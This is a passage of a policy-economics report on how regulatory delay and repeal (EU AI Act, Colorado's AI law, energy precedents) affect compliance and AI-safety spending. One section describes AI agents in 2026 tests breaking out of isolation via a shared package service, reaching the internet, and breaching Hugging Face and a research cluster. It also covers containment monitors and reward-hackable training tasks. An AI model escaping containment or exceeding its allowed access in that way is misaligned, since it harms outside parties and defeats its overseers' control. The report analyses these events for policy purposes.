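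Mondaq attributes the change to compliance costs for small businesses and school districts, fears that companies would leave the state, and the lack of a matching federal policy. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* also reports that the technology industry worried companies would avoid doing business in Colorado. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the replacement had broad support from both parties. A change of government is therefore less likely to restore the original duties than if the vote had split along party lines.

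The new law drops the impact assessments, risk-management programmes, annual reviews and reports to the attorney general. It also removes the specific duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, though ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care.

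| Duty | Who | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Developer | Tell deployers about intended and harmful uses, training data, known limits and human review |
| Updates | Developer | Tell deployers about important changes within a reasonable time |
| Notice | Deployer | Tell people that it uses the system; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation | Deployer | Explain the system's role within 30 days of an adverse decision |
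| Correction and review | Deployer | Help people correct their data; offer human review where commercially reasonable |
| Records | Both | Keep evidence of compliance for at least three years |

Most frontier developers can avoid these duties for a general chatbot, because the law exempts a chatbot if nobody markets it or sets it up for such decisions and an acceptable-use policy forbids using it for them.

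Enforcement may also be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and documentation duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before facing legal action. For the 2026–27 financial year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 extra full-time employees. The budget may grow, since the law will apply for only half of that year, but companies have little reason to expect frequent investigations at this level of funding.

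As of December 2026, Colorado's replacement law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it. The attorney general has until the same day to adopt rules on explanations, corrections and human review, so companies could receive the final details on the day they have to start following them.

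### What early preparation cost

Suppose a company that sells hiring software in the European Union spent €1 million to be ready by August 2026, and pays €200,000 a year to maintain its records and keep staff in place. The duties now start 16 months later. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, spending the €1 million early costs the company about €120,000, and maintaining the programme in the meantime costs another €250,000. If the company has to redo 30 per cent of the work when the standards arrive, that adds about €265,000, for a total loss of roughly €635,000.

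A rival that waited avoided this loss but risked missing the original deadline. If missing it would have cost €2 million in sales, waiting was the better choice only if the rival thought a delay was more than 76 per cent likely. If missing it would have cost €500,000, the threshold was 44 per cent. A company could reasonably have been that confident after the political agreement in May 2026, but less so in November 2025, when it had only the Commission's proposal to go on.

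As in the worked example, a delay costs more when the investment loses value quickly. Compliance software may lose value quickly if it works with only one version of a model.

Early preparation for Colorado's act could be more costly because the state cancelled several duties outright. If a company had spent $1 million preparing, including $600,000 on impact assessments and risk management, 60% of its spending would have gone on work the law no longer requires. It could still use some of that work to find faults in its products or defend itself against a discrimination claim, but if it had waited, it would not have needed to pay for any of that work to comply with the law.

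A company that rewrote its contracts to match the draft replacement also risked having to rewrite them again. According to Mondaq, the March draft left companies to settle liability through contracts and existing law. The final law instead voids contract clauses that make one company cover the cost of another's discrimination from using automated systems for important decisions. Companies therefore need to review their contracts with AI suppliers immediately, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

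### What early compliers kept

Much of the early compliance work is still useful, particularly to a company that sells in both the European Union and Colorado. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the new Colorado law as focusing on transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, and a company needs some of the same material to meet its European duties.

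| Early work | Use in the European Union | Use in Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-management programme | Required from December 2027 for standalone systems | No longer required |
| Technical documentation | Required from December 2027 | Source for the information deployers must receive |
| Automatic logs | Required from December 2027 | Can support the three-year record-keeping duty |
| Human oversight | Required from December 2027 | Reviewers need training and the power to change decisions |

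Selling in several places protects an investment less if their governments influence one another. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites the European delay and the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws as signs of the concern about overregulation that led Colorado to rewrite its act. Europe's political agreement in May cannot have prompted the draft that Colorado's working group published in March, but the Commission's proposal had been public since November. A company that had treated the two laws as independent would have underestimated the chance of losing both reasons to invest at about the same time.

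Customers can also want evidence of good practice regardless of what the law requires. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) summarises a German study which found that client demands, as well as regulation, led companies to formalise their work on explaining AI decisions. Other research in the review found that leading companies were adding responsible-AI criteria to their purchasing rules. The hiring-software company in the example above would recover its loss if being ready early brought in about €500,000 a year in extra profit during the delay. That is a lot for a €1 million programme, but one large contract might be enough.

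A company that complies early may also learn more about what regulators want. The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test systems under official supervision. The 2026 regulation allows the AI Office to create one for the whole European Union, with priority access for smaller companies. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty is necessary because regulators and companies have to work out together what general rules mean for a particular system. This is a good argument for flexible rules, but the first companies pay to work out what the rules mean, and their rivals can later use that knowledge for free. A sandbox that cost participants little would make this fairer and, like the staged plan in the worked example, let them learn about the standard before committing much money.

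### Budgets for internal teams

A delay can also weaken the case within a company for spending on AI safety. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of industry work on responsible AI, which covers fairness, transparency, privacy and safety. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. The teams responsible for it therefore need strong arguments, such as a legal deadline, to win money and staff.

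Deng and colleagues urge policymakers to use the "signaling power of anticipated regulation" to encourage companies to build up these teams. Several of their findings suggest that rules influence companies. European practitioners were consistently more aware of responsible-AI issues than those elsewhere, and often attributed this to EU law, especially the data-protection rules. Before the AI Act took effect, some had already consulted people involved in drafting it so that their tools would fit its requirements.

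However, awareness does not always lead to funding. In finance, human resources and health care, where anti-discrimination and privacy laws already apply, companies often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely supported it adequately or assigned qualified staff to it.

An expected rule probably helps teams get funding, and postponing it probably makes their requests easier to refuse, but the size of the effect is unknown. Of the studies reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments, so they are better evidence of what practitioners think than of what companies spend. The review covers studies published up to August 2025, three months before the Commission proposed its delay. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which gives them a good view of industry practice but also an interest in how others see it.

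The effect of a delay probably depends on when companies set their budgets. Suppose a company sets each year's budget in the autumn. In November 2025, a team that needed money to meet the August 2026 deadline would have had to request it just as the Commission proposed postponing that deadline. The same team would find it easier to get money for 2027, because the new deadline for standalone systems is in December of that year. A team working on medical devices has until August 2028, so its managers could postpone most of the spending for another year.

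In Colorado, a team hired mainly to run impact assessments lost the legal reason for its work. Its employer could dismiss the specialists, but would have to recruit and train new ones if another law required similar work. A company that also sells in Europe and expects the December 2027 date to hold has a good reason to keep them. If it expects another postponement, it has less reason to keep them, but if it dismisses them and the duties begin on time, it may lack experienced staff.

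## Safety spending by AI developers without a binding rule

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computer systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three similar incidents. Both companies strengthened their safeguards within weeks, although no law specified how they had to contain a model during testing. Their response is the best evidence so far that safety infrastructure benefits the companies that invest in it.

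The evidence is imperfect because California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act already applied to frontier developers, and fear of those laws may explain part of the spending.

### The July break-ins

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents found flaws in a shared service for storing software packages, turned it into a message board and used it to reach the internet. Many were stuck on hacking exercises that no OpenAI model had solved, so they looked for answers elsewhere. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and later took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

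OpenAI already had tools that could have limited the damage. It used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of models in many of its training runs, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software around a model in ChatGPT can make such attacks over 100 times less likely. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a security tool had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, two weeks before the breach.

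Anthropic's models faced fewer barriers because someone had mistakenly left internet access open in a test environment run by an outside company. The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

Extending existing monitors to these tests would have cost much less than building a secure facility, yet neither company had fully done so. Managers probably undervalued the protection because they had never seen a loss of this kind. Developers may therefore spend less on safety than their own interests justify, at least until something goes wrong.

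### What the companies changed

The table draws on four 2026 publications: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and *Managing frontier AI risk*, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Reinforcement learning is a training stage in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks.

| Company | Change | Kind | Can outsiders verify it? |
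|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Stronger isolation; training clusters cut off from the internet | Durable infrastructure | Only with inside access |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of all tool-using training and tests of its strongest models | Durable software with a running cost | Outside assessors are examining monitoring |
| OpenAI | Two-week halt to reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Temporary pause, now over | No |
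| OpenAI | Largest reinforcement-learning run held until 28 August | Temporary pause, now over | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra held back from release | Temporary pause | Yes, because customers cannot buy it |
| OpenAI | Staff redirected to security, safety and alignment | Unclear; no number or end date | No |
| OpenAI | Automatic shutdown after severe alerts | Promise | Not yet |
| Anthropic | Software that blocks attempts to escape a test | Durable software | Only with inside access |
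| Anthropic | Stronger isolation for high-risk hacking tests | Durable infrastructure | Only with inside access |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models suspended | Temporary pause, now over | Yes, by the testers |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning suspended for several weeks | Temporary pause, mostly over | No |
| Anthropic | Safety practices for outside testers | Promise by the testers | Partly, by the testers |
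| Anthropic | Controls to stop staff running agents with weaker safeguards | Promise; under construction | Not yet |

The durable changes are almost all software or new ways of configuring existing computers. Anthropic's new software monitors for a model that probes its surroundings aggressively or unexpectedly gains internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI's detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything worrying to slower, more expensive automated investigators. After the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

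A pause has a lasting effect only through what the company builds or learns during it. OpenAI used its pause to isolate its research systems, and Anthropic used its pause to adapt its escape detector for training. Once they finished that work, both companies had a strong commercial reason to resume.

Anthropic had also begun a large security project in April, before it knew about any of the incidents. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security. Teams could return once they met set criteria, and most had met them by early summer. The company also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights.

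This project is stronger evidence of private benefit than the August changes because no scandal prompted it. Anthropic thought its new Mythos model would attract well-resourced attackers and that its controls were no longer adequate for its own use of autonomous agents. But in this project Anthropic overlooked tests run by outside companies, the source of the July disclosures.

Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning tasks for about a month. It flagged over 10 per cent of the tasks in use for problems such as broken instructions or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. Repairing them made training safer and probably also made the models more useful to customers, so developers need little encouragement from a regulator to do this kind of work.

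### What outsiders can check

*OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had suspended some reinforcement learning for several weeks, so this narrower pause had probably begun by the time of that report. Both accounts can be true, but nobody outside the company could have known about the suspension before Anthropic disclosed it.

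OpenAI has since let some outside assessors into the company. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. METR will examine alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

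The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI instead links the assessments to its commitments under the White House accord.

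### Pledges dropped and missed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, according to the company's summary of its voluntary commitments. It originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in 2026. It now publishes goals for security, safeguards, alignment and public policy in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*.

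Anthropic still paused some of its training and testing that summer, but dropping the pledge left it freer to decide when to pause and for how long. This matters to its rivals, since a developer is more willing to slow down if it can count on others to do the same.

Also in 2023, OpenAI made the pledge that Arbel cites, to give a safety team 20 per cent of the company's secured computing power over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 after giving it, according to Arbel, only 1 to 2 per cent.

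A pledge of computing power is especially easy to break, because the company can move the chips to product development without selling or rebuilding anything. Money already spent on shielding is a more credible sign of commitment.

Companies can also neglect a safeguard without deciding to drop it. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. Until April 2026 it did not run them on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had already paid to develop the filters, so the lapse is little evidence about its budget, but it shows that a company can fund a safeguard and then fail to use it.

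### Disclosed spending

Neither company's account of its changes gives a total safety budget or the number of people who work on safety. The public figures measure different things.

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2026: about 20 per cent | Computing used for monitoring, relative to the inference it monitors | Staff, and work that OpenAI does not monitor |
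| OpenAI, 2023: 20 per cent | Computing power promised to one safety team, as a share of what OpenAI had secured by then | What the team received |
| Outside experts, 2026: $4 million to $15 million | Computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in | Staff, delays and rebuilding |
| Anthropic, 2026: about 150 people | Product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy | Researchers who also moved, and permanent safety staff |

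The experts gave their estimate to Fortune for *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI said only that the work came at great cost and delayed its research.

Inference is the computing needed to run a model, as opposed to training it. At Epoch AI's estimate of $8.5 million per megawatt a year, inference that occupies 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity costs $850 million a year. If monitoring it adds a 20 per cent overhead, the developer pays another $170 million every year, which is more than the $100 million price of the test facility in the worked example. OpenAI has not disclosed how much inference it monitors, and it says the overhead varies a lot between workloads.

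Hardly any of the cost of monitoring is sunk, so a developer that fears a repeal has no reason to delay it. The developer can stop paying at any time. Without a rule, it will continue only if monitoring prevents enough damage to justify the cost. At $170 million a year, monitoring would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $5 billion loss by 3.4 percentage points to break even. A developer may consider that good value soon after a break-in, but less so after several years without one.

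### Why a developer sells safety

Many safety improvements pay for themselves through sales. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Nikita Tsoy models one AI provider whose clients build competing products on its model. The provider does some safety training, negotiates a fee with each client, and leaves the clients to do more safety training if they want it. A client's cost per unit of output is

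c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

where n is the provider's safety training, k is the client's own, and ρ, which is between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's work carries over to the client's product. The cost of accidents falls as total safety training, k + n^ρ, increases. The term a covers costs that more safety training cannot reduce, while b and β determine how much the client gains from more training and how quickly.

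Each client has a level of safety that it considers worth paying for, and it makes up the difference only if the provider falls short. Clients therefore save money when the provider does more on safety. The provider can charge them part of that saving, but never all of it, because the clients bargain too.

To illustrate the model, suppose the provider's safety work saves its clients $100 million in total if the provider spends $25 million, and $200 million if it spends $100 million. The industry's net gain is $75 million from the smaller programme and $100 million from the larger one. But if the provider captures half the saving, it earns $25 million from the smaller programme and only breaks even on the larger one, so it spends $25 million, a quarter of what would be best for the industry.

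If the clients make up for the provider's underinvestment, the finished products are just as safe but cost more to produce. If the clients rely entirely on the provider, the products can be less safe. Tsoy suggests that a government could correct the underinvestment by subsidising the provider and taxing the companies that benefit to recover part of the cost.

The provider invests more in safety when it has more clients, because the same work serves all of them. Fiercer competition between a given number of clients can reduce that investment, because their profits shrink and they can pay less for safety. The provider invests more when it charges a flat subscription than when it charges by usage.

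The model covers routine errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice, but excludes catastrophic risks. It also fits the July break-ins poorly, because Hugging Face suffered the damage as an outsider and clients cannot fix weak containment in a developer's laboratory by doing more safety training themselves. Clients might still avoid a developer with a bad reputation, but that gives developers a much weaker incentive than a fee for a safer product.

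### How a weak standard can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that even when developers already invest in safety for their own reasons, a minimum standard can reduce safety if it applies only to the companies that adapt a model. In the paper's model, a general developer brings an AI system to some level of safety, and a specialist can then make it safer. The two agree in advance how to divide the revenue, which rises with the system's final level of safety.

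The results below use the values from the paper's example, in which two companies split revenue equally, revenue equals the level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

| | No rule | Minimum of 0.40 for the specialist only | Minimum of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
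| Developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever it receives. A developer that does less safety work therefore ends up with a less safe product and less revenue. With the weak rule, the developer can do nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist reach 0.40. It loses some revenue but saves all of its safety costs. With these values, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the specialist reduces safety.

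Suitable standards for both companies double safety and raise both companies' profits. Neither company would invest that much alone, because it could not trust the other to do its part. Repealing the weak rule would raise safety from 0.40 to 0.50, while repealing the pair of standards would halve safety and cut both companies' profits by a quarter. Developers covered by such standards would therefore have a commercial reason to defend them.

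Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In Tsoy's model, clients already make up for a provider's poor safety work without any rule. The provider negotiates its fee after doing the work, so neglecting safety lowers the fee. A minimum standard for clients therefore gives the provider no new way to pass on the cost of its neglect.

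Which result is more realistic probably depends on the form of the contract. A developer that sets prices after training its model is closer to Tsoy's provider, while one that signs a long-term revenue-sharing agreement before training is closer to the developer in the table. In both models, the regulator can enforce the standard, so neither shows what happens when companies expect enforcement to stop.

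### Liability and insurance

A developer may also invest in safety to avoid paying for the harm it causes. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the break-in in August 2026, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to CyberScoop. In November, California sued the company. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. Ordinary liability can survive the repeal of a safety rule, unless the repealing law also blocks lawsuits.

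Liability is a weak incentive to prevent the largest accidents because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets faces a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer can expect to pay only $50 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $200 million a year would benefit society but lose money for the developer's shareholders. The incentive is weaker still if the developer expects a government rescue.

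Insurance can improve safety if the insurer sets conditions. The insurer can charge riskier developers more, inspect them, require safety practices and refuse to cover a company that falls short. But a developer has less reason to be careful when an insurer will pay for the damage. Insurers have also sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged practices that protect a company in court without making anyone safer.

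Trout argues that insurance has the most potential to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm people other than customers, because customers already push companies to prevent smaller product failures. He thinks insurance could do this for frontier AI only with a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, and a law requiring them to buy catastrophe cover. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though he says it did not fund the research. A legislature could repeal the insurance requirement too, so only the cover developers buy voluntarily counts as protection against rollback.

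### What would survive a rollback

Most of the durable safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic added in 2026 would probably remain if a safety rule were repealed, because little of the work depended on one. Isolation and monitoring protect the companies' systems and model weights. A developer that removed these safeguards would risk another break-in, more lawsuits and further delays to its research. No published figures allow an estimate of this spending in dollars.

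The companies could still use the tools less. Human reviewers at Anthropic wrongly dismissed some flawed training tasks that its monitors had flagged, so the tasks stayed in use longer. thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that David Robinson, the former OpenAI employee who criticised the September accord, argued that rules and laws are not enough without a strong safety culture. After a rollback, a developer under pressure to cut costs could monitor fewer workloads or give staff longer to respond to alerts, and outsiders might not notice.

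Safeguards in products should also last where customers value them. But OpenAI accepts that the protections on its Astra model will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It plans to adjust them to reduce these interruptions, and competition could push it to loosen them too far.

Outside assessments are more vulnerable because they take staff time and may produce embarrassing findings, while much of the benefit goes to the public and rival developers. OpenAI has agreed only to a first phase, and without legal or political pressure it would have less reason to begin another.

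Safety work that developers have not yet started is the least likely to go ahead without a binding rule. Neither company's account of its changes mentions radio-frequency shielding, double-door entrances or hardware that verifies how chips are used. If serious break-ins did not persuade developers to pay for these measures, probably only a rule, a subsidy or a large customer will.

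## How the policy environment changes the answer

A rule or subsidy will lead developers to pay for such measures only if they expect it to last. The five cases differ in how governments made and withdrew their policies, and in how much investors stood to lose.

| Case | Legal form | Form of withdrawal | How sunk | Private benefit | Measured response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal pollution controls | Agency regulations | Court rulings; partial repeal | Almost wholly | Very small | Scrubbers 12 points less likely by 2009 where states had an extra chance of exemption | Strong |
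| Clean-energy tax credits | Federal statutes | Repeated expiry; cut short in 2025 | Mostly | Large, from selling power | Wind installations fell 76 to 90 per cent after three lapses | Strong on the lapses, weak on 2025 |
| Federal AI policy | Executive orders, a proposed rule, a voluntary accord | Revocation by a new president | Small sums | Moderate; tests are reusable | None measured | No spending data |
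| EU and Colorado AI laws | Statutes | Delay; replacement before the start date | Mostly, but small sums | Some, from customers | None measured | Mainly interviews and surveys |
| Safety spending without a rule | Company policies and pledges | Companies dropped or missed pledges | Little for monitoring, more for isolation | Large after the break-ins | New safeguards within weeks | Company accounts without budgets |

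The wind and coal figures measure different things, so the large gap between them can be misleading. Dorsey compared two groups of plant owners who both faced the main risk of annulment, one of which had an extra legal argument, so his estimate leaves out the effect of the shared risk. The wind figures cover the whole country. They also reflect projects that developers had brought forward to beat a deadline, so they exaggerate the lasting loss.

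Statutes did not reliably outlast regulations. The 2012 mercury limits, which an agency set by regulation, are still in force, while Congress curtailed the 2022 tax credits after three years and Colorado replaced its act before it took effect. Timing is a better guide than legal form. Most coal plants had already paid for their mercury controls when the Supreme Court ruled, whereas no one had yet had to comply with Colorado's act when the state replaced it.

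None of the AI rules that governments withdrew or postponed required a secure building. Such a building is more like a scrubber than a reporting system, so the coal evidence is a better guide to it than the AI cases.

### States with a history of repeal

A government's record on one policy can affect how firms respond to another. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) studied American states that required electricity suppliers to get part of their power from renewable sources. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. Fabrizio took such a repeal as a sign that a state might also abandon its renewable mandate.

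The detailed estimates below are preliminary and come from the slides *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011). They cover 1990 to 2010 and give the average megawatts of new renewable capacity per state each year, for states that adopted a mandate.

| | Before the mandate | After the mandate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier repeal | 28 | 204 | 176 |
| Earlier repeal | 45 | 108 | 63 |

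Fabrizio then adjusted for fixed differences between states, national trends, electricity prices and other influences on demand. After these adjustments, a mandate added about 8 megawatts a year in a state with no earlier repeal and 0.4 in a state with one, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The size of both estimates depends on the baseline she chose, so the contrast between them matters more. The Daily Free Press' *BU prof. finds hidden costs in clean resources* quotes her as saying there was no increase in the states with a repeal. That fits the adjusted estimate but not the raw averages.

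Regional demand provides Fabrizio's best evidence that the states that repealed restructuring were not simply worse places to build. She measured how much more renewable power each state needed to meet its own mandate, and how much its region needed. Firms in states with a repeal responded about 88 per cent less strongly to their own state's shortfall, but no less strongly to the region's. If local conditions had been the main obstacle, both responses should have been weaker.

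The sample is small, with only 26 yearly observations of states that had a mandate in force and had already repealed restructuring. Such a repeal is also an indirect measure of what investors feared. Some of those fears later proved reasonable. Project Finance International's *State renewables standards increasingly vulnerable* reports that eight states have let their renewable targets expire and that Montana repealed its mandate in 2021.

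The result suggests that AI developers may judge a new testing rule partly by what happened to earlier AI rules. Colorado's next AI law may have less effect on investment because of the fate of its first, even if legislators do not intend to change the new one.

### Is uncertainty worse than regulation?

In *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, written for the Brookings Institution, Vinals Musquera and Brennen (2026) argue that studies of regulation itself give mixed results, while studies of regulatory uncertainty consistently find that it discourages investment and innovation. They define uncertainty as a lack of clarity about what the rules are or how officials will apply and enforce them. That definition fits a vague rule better than a clear one that may be repealed.

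Vinals Musquera and Brennen cite Stern (2016), *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, which found that the first company to bring a new type of medical device to American regulators waited 7.2 months, or 34 per cent, longer for approval than later entrants. They add that the delays shrink when regulators issue objective guidance. A pioneer in AI testing could face similar delays, but the finding doesn't show how companies respond when they expect a rule to disappear.

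Evidence on capital investment is more relevant to rollback. In *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, Gulen and Ion (2016) used an index based on news coverage and found that American firms invested less when policy was more uncertain, especially if their investments were harder to reverse. According to a summary by the CFA Institute (2016), rising uncertainty may account for about a third of the 32 per cent fall in capital investment between 2007 and 2009, and the effects can last for up to eight quarters. The one-third estimate needs caution because a financial crisis both raises uncertainty and cuts investment.

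Elections provide a cleaner test because their dates do not depend on the economy. Jens (2017), in *Political uncertainty and investment*, found that investment fell 5 per cent before elections for state governor, and up to 15 per cent among the most exposed firms.

Research spending may respond differently. *The Bright Side of Political Uncertainty* (Atanassov, Julio and Leng, 2024) found that firms spent more on research and development around close elections for governor. *Research finds political uncertainty leads to growth, innovation* (Irwin-Gish, 2025) gives Atanassov's example of a firm considering $9 million of research on solar panels. The research is worth $7.26 million in a stable political environment and $11.23 million before an election that could change environmental policy. A wider range of outcomes makes the research more valuable because the firm can lose no more than the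 $9 million, but can invest further if the election goes its way. The same reasoning applies to the $10 million of design and site work in the worked example, because the developer can decide on the rest of the spending after the vote.

Bhattacharya, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *What Affects Innovation More*, found the opposite for innovation. Across 43 countries from 1976 to 2010, patent counts, citations and originality fell by between 1.8 and 3.5 per cent in the year after a national election. The decline was concentrated in exploratory and influential patents, and research spending fell too. The two studies cover different elections and firms, and neither establishes how an AI developer would respond.

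Bhattacharya and colleagues also come closest to comparing policy with uncertainty about policy. They found that whether the left was in power made no significant difference to innovation. But left and right are broad categories, and the comparison is not between a strict safety rule and a lax one.

Studies of particular rules do find effects. Vinals Musquera and Brennen themselves cite research finding that companies heavily exposed to European markets lost an average of 8 per cent of their profits after the EU's data-protection law took effect. In Stern's industry, the Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators* summarises research by Parker Rogers which suggests that deregulating medical devices increased innovation and could bring benefits of up to $55 billion a year if the pattern holds for other devices.

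The Brookings claim is therefore well supported for buildings and equipment but contested for research. The Brookings title goes further than the evidence, because studies can agree on the direction of an effect without showing that it is larger than the effect of regulation. Still, the studies of capital investment are the relevant ones for a shielded test facility.

### When investment protects the rule

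Developers' actions may affect the chance of repeal, although the analysis so far has assumed they don't. Companies that have already paid to comply with a rule can have reason to defend it, as utilities did with the mercury standards. Repeal also saves industry less money once companies have finished spending on compliance.

Suppose repeal is 40 per cent likely if no developer has built a test facility by the time of the vote, and 5 per cent likely if all of them have. The developer in the worked example waits when the chance of repeal is above 10 per cent. Developers like this one are therefore right to wait if they expect one another to wait, and right to build if they expect one another to build, so either expectation is self-fulfilling even though the law and the costs are the same.

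Now suppose there are seven developers and each new facility lowers the chance of repeal by five percentage points. The table shows the choice facing one developer.

| Others that build | Chance of repeal if this developer also builds | Building now ($m) | Waiting ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 21.8 | 32.7 |
| 2 | 25% | 32.7 | 38.2 |
| 4 | 15% | 43.6 | 43.6 |
| 5 | 10% | 49.1 | 46.4 |
| 6 | 5% | 54.5 | 49.1 |

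The developer is indifferent at 15 per cent instead of 10, because building now also makes repeal less likely. It builds if it expects at least five of the other six to build.

A government could use this to get all seven developers to build for less money. If it approaches them one at a time, and each assumes that no later developer will build, the first needs a grant of $10.9 million, the second $8.2 million, the third $5.5 million and the fourth $2.7 million. The fifth needs only a token sum, and the last two build without a grant. The total is about $27 million, compared with $76 million if all seven received $10.9 million each.

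These figures are invented, and the real feedback could be weaker or reversed. A company that has already built a facility might still want repeal to save on running costs, and legislators might decide that a rule is unnecessary once everyone complies. But because there are only a handful of frontier developers, one large company's decision could plausibly affect a vote.

### Promises that become costly to keep

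Economists call a policy time-inconsistent if a government has good reason to promise it before firms invest and good reason to abandon it afterwards. The permanent subsidy of $1.1 million a year from the worked example has this problem. The government offers it to get the facility built, but once the facility exists, cancelling the payments saves the treasury $10.9 million in present value and leaves the facility in place. A developer that foresees this will ignore the offer and delay building because the government is free to cancel.

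Italy cut subsidies for renewable energy after producers had built their plants. Oxford Law's *What Investors Really Want* (2016) reports that investors claimed a breach of their legitimate expectations, usually under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. As of 2016, tribunals had seldom upheld such claims, though many were still pending. Italy decided to leave the treaty.

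A safety rule can fail before anyone complies with it. Suppose a government announces that it will ban the sale of untested models in two years. If no developer has a testing facility by the deadline, enforcing the ban would take every frontier model off the market, so the government may well postpone it. Developers that expect a postponement have less reason to build a facility.

Once developers have built their facilities, regulators are tempted to require more of them. The owner of a finished facility will accept an expensive new requirement as long as complying costs less than closing the facility or leaving the market. Sunk investment can therefore make a rule less likely to be repealed while exposing the investor to stricter requirements.

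Reputation restrains governments to some extent. A government that wants developers to build new facilities every few years loses future investment if it breaks its word. It has less to lose if it needs only one round of construction, and it may hardly care about future investment if it expects to lose the next election.

### Ways to make policy credible

A statute is harder to change than an executive order, and that stability can help attract investment. Holburn (2012) compares Texas, where the legislature wrote a renewable standard into law, with Ontario, where ministers pursued targets through directives. By 2010 Texas had far exceeded its 2015 goal of 5,880 megawatts, while Ontario had barely reached half of its 2,700-megawatt target for that year. Holburn presents regulatory risk as one of several causes, and Texas also has a lot of wind. Statutes can also be short-lived, as Colorado's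 AI act and the 2022 tax credits were, so it is risky to rely on a statute alone.

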